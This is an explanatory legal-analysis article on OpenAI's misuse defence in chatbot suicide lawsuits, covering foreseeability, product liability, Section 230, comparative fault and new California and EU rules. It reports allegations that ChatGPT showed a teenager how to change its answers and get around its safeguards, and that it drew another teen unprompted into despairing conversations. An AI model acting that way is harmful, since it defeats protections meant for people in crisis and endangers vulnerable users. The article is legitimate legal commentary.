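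American product law makes a similar distinction. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It is also defective if it caused the injury and the maker can't show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under California's standard jury instructions, a maker that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the only cause of the injury.

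### Cars are not meant to crash

In 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when it collided head-on with another car, and the steering mechanism struck his head. He claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car safe in a collision, because collisions are not part of a car's intended use. A federal appeals court had accepted that argument in a different case in 1966.

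In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument that a carmaker has no duty to design for collisions because they aren't a car's intended use. The judges agreed that "automobiles are not made for the purpose of colliding with each other", but reasoned that collisions are a frequent and inevitable part of normal driving, so a maker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they cause. This became known as the crashworthiness rule. It doesn't require a crash-proof car, and the maker is responsible only for the extra harm that its design caused.

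The parallel with chatbots is fairly close, since OpenAI did not build ChatGPT for suicidal crises but many people use it during them. The parallel is weaker in that Larsen did not mean to crash. In *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co.* (1984), a woman who had used a car in a suicide attempt and then changed her mind argued that a safety feature would have let her stop. A federal court in New Mexico ruled her use unforeseeable as a matter of law.

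*Daniell* helps OpenAI, but Ford had little reason to expect what the plaintiff did. OpenAI, by contrast, estimated in 2025 that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats. If only 1% of them tried to get around a safeguard, that would be over 10,000 people a week, and misuse that frequent is hard to call extraordinary.

### OpenAI's defense in the Raine case

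OpenAI's argument has four steps:

1. The terms of use prohibit anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. They also prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm, or bypassing its protections.
2. Adam broke these rules.
3. His misuse was unforeseeable.
4. That misuse caused his death, to the extent that anything about ChatGPT did.

In the filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The company also cites a clause under which use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

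The terms of use are probably the weakest part of a company's defense. California courts have held since the 1960s that a seller can't use a contract to escape strict liability, which applies to defective products even if the seller was careful. California also lets minors cancel most of their contracts. A rule against bypassing the safeguards also does nothing to stop a person who wants to die.

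Whether Adam broke the rules is partly a question of fact that the transcripts may answer. PC Gamer reports in *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, finds it amazing that OpenAI would blame Adam for violating its terms. Edelson thinks Adam used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. If ChatGPT showed Adam how to change its answers, as his parents allege, then he circumvented the safeguard with the product's help.

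On foreseeability, the parents stress in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, as millions of teenagers do. They also allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide in 2024 and again in early 2025. In a memorandum attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for other families make the broader claim that ChatGPT's humanlike manner is "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users". That is a good argument about emotional dependence, but it doesn't directly address users circumventing safeguards.

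Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a similar defense, in which OpenAI argued that it could not have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning. That argument is harder to make about Adam, whose messages OpenAI's system allegedly flagged more than 200 times. A court might still have to decide whether a company "knows" something that its classifier flagged but no employee read.

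The parents dispute the last step by pointing to what ChatGPT did for Adam. They also say OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law. But they have to prove that better safeguards would probably have saved Adam. A safeguard that saved 40% of people in his position would clearly be worth building, but no single family could show that it would probably have saved their child. OpenAI can also argue that he would have found the same information elsewhere, though that doesn't answer the claim that ChatGPT drew him away from other people.

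### Whose words, and what kind of thing?

OpenAI also invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. For the law to cover ChatGPT, a court would have to accept that its replies come from someone else, such as the user or the people who wrote its training text.

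The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. His reading seems better because the law treats anyone who helps create a piece of information as a provider of that information, and ChatGPT does more than pass on what a user typed.

It is less settled whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If a judge agrees, the families may lose their strict liability claims.

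In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. She was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. But the ruling came early in the case, which settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes.

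The families could lose on this point and still continue their cases. In the California suits against social media companies, the judge dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 but let negligence claims go ahead, according to *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024). If the same happened here, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Showing that a better design existed may be difficult, because nobody programs a chatbot's replies one by one. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words. But this difficulty applies mainly to the model, since an alert to a parent or a memory of earlier warning signs is more like ordinary software, and an expert can describe what it should have done.

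### When the injured person is partly to blame

In California, a jury can divide responsibility under a system called comparative fault. The state's Supreme Court extended it to defective products in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a case about a driver who died when his car's door flew open in a crash. There was evidence that he had been drinking and was not wearing his shoulder belt. If a jury sets a family's losses at $10 million and assigns 30% of the fault to the person who died, the family receives $7 million.

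Even if Adam misused ChatGPT, OpenAI could still owe his parents most of the damages. His misuse would be a complete defense only if it was both unforeseeable and the sole cause of the harm.

Suicide complicates this because courts have traditionally treated it as an intervening cause, a later act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court made it easier to hold a defendant responsible for a suicide if the defendant had intentionally caused serious mental distress. For negligence, the family had to show that the distress produced an impulse the person could not control. This distinction gives the Raines a reason to argue that OpenAI loosened its rules on purpose.

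Another exception covers people with a duty to prevent the suicide, such as hospital staff. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to extend that duty to church counselors who had advised a suicidal young man. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot has even less responsibility than a pastor. The families can answer that the pastors were accused only of failing to help, while ChatGPT allegedly made things worse.

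Where there is a duty to prevent a patient's suicide, it makes little sense to blame the patient for attempting it. New Jersey's Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), when it refused to let a hospital and its staff use a suicidal patient's self-harm to reduce their liability. The same reasoning would suit a safeguard that a company built for people in crisis. If the safeguard is meant to withstand users who try to get past it, a user's attempt is a poor excuse for its failure. But courts have applied this reasoning mainly to hospitals and jails, which have far more control over a person than a chatbot does.

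California judges a minor's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience, so a jury could find a 16-year-old partly at fault, but probably less so than an adult. The case for holding the company responsible is also stronger once a user mentions suicide, because the company then has reason to expect danger to that particular user, rather than only being able to predict that some of its users will be at risk.

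### Does a safeguard prove that the misuse was foreseeable?

Suppose a company trains its model to keep refusing dangerous requests when users give false reasons for them. The company must have expected some users to lie, or it would not have spent money on the training. This inference is sound but limited in several ways.

OpenAI says it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions since early 2023, two years before Adam died, so it expected people to ask for them. Its safety summaries date from May 2026 and are little evidence of what it foresaw in 2025, because it may have learned from his death. US federal courts don't allow later repairs as evidence of negligence or a defect, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court declined to apply it to strict liability in *Ault v. International Harvester*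 (1974).

A safeguard against one kind of circumvention doesn't prove that the company foresaw every other kind. A company that expected users to give false reasons might not have expected the model to become less cautious over months of conversation. That distinction may not help the company much, because in *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986) the California Supreme Court said that a court deciding whether a duty exists looks at the general kind of harm, not the particular plaintiff's injury.

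Foreseeability alone does not make a company liable either. A car maker that installs airbags has foreseen crashes, but the airbags alone do not prove that the car is defective. They are also evidence that the maker took care, though the jury still has to decide whether the protection was good enough.

A prohibition in the terms of use is weaker evidence that a company foresaw a misuse than a working safeguard against it. Apple's iTunes terms long prohibited using the software to develop nuclear weapons, but that is little evidence that Apple expected anyone to try. Still, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that nobody could have foreseen a user bypassing its protections if it also relies on its rule against bypassing them.

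The worry that treating safeguards as admissions would discourage companies from building them seems exaggerated. The test is what a reasonable maker would have foreseen, so a company can't avoid that test by not building safeguards. The California court made a related point in *Ault*, where it thought a mass producer was unlikely to forgo improvements and risk many more lawsuits.

The worry is more serious for records of weaknesses than for safeguards. Leaving out a safeguard may lead to more people being harmed and more families suing, but a company that doesn't write down a weakness mostly just leaves families with less evidence. In National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a lawyer expects plaintiffs to demand safety tests and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Juries may also punish companies for their candor. W. Kip Viscusi,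 the economist who criticized safety caps, found in 2000 that mock jurors tended to penalize car companies for having weighed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement.

A sensible rule would let a jury treat an earlier safeguard as evidence both that the company foresaw the misuse and that it took care to prevent it. Lawmakers could then require companies to keep records of misuse, so that no company gains by staying ignorant of it. Regulators could also accept confidential reports of near misses, as NASA does from American pilots.

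### Where the cases stand

On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a single judge could take over. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California. By August, Microsoft was also a defendant, and the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

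*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits by December 1. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father says ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, describes no attempt to get around a safeguard. If its account is right, a misuse defense would be much weaker in Mathias's case than in Adam's.

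KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, also from December 1, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Neither outlet mentions a trial date. In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit over two deaths because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)), a reason that has little bearing on who is right.

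On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and are seeking civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring stronger protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had sued in June. Levy connects the suits to Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims over children's safety in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

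These suits use the circumvention argument against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states cite easily bypassed guardrails as part of a façade of safety. If a teenager can defeat a safeguard that a company advertises, that supports the claim that the advertising was misleading. Because the states' main charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, it also depends less on proving what caused any one death.

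OpenAI responds that its protections for young users lead the industry and that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The second point is true, and *Larsen* didn't require perfection. But acknowledging that any system can fail is in tension with claiming that a user's success in getting past it was unforeseeable.

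### New rules in California and Europe

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts tools such as customer service bots. The law may well cover ChatGPT, since the definition depends on what a chatbot can do and not only on how its maker describes it.

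SB 243 bars a company from offering such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services, and the company must publish the details. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

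From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. This partly solves the problem of missing records. But these requirements don't specifically address users who keep trying after a refusal. The extra duties toward minors apply only when the company knows the user's age, so companies have a reason to avoid learning it.

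A second California law, AB 316, stops a company from defending itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles several questions that remain open in San Francisco. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must pass national laws to implement it, and those laws will cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behavior of children. A company can't exclude its liability by contract, so a clause saying that people use ChatGPT at their sole risk would not protect it. Compensation can cover medically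 recognized psychological harm as well as death and physical injury.

The injured person still has to prove that a defect existed and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts may also reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault, so companies and injured people in Europe will still argue over blame.

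A company could also argue that a harmful reply is information, which the preamble says is not a product. The EU's top court ruled in 2021 that a newspaper with an inaccurate health tip was not a defective product, and the company might try to extend that ruling to chatbot replies. Families would have a better chance if they focused on the software around the reply, such as a classifier that missed obvious danger or an alert that never went out.
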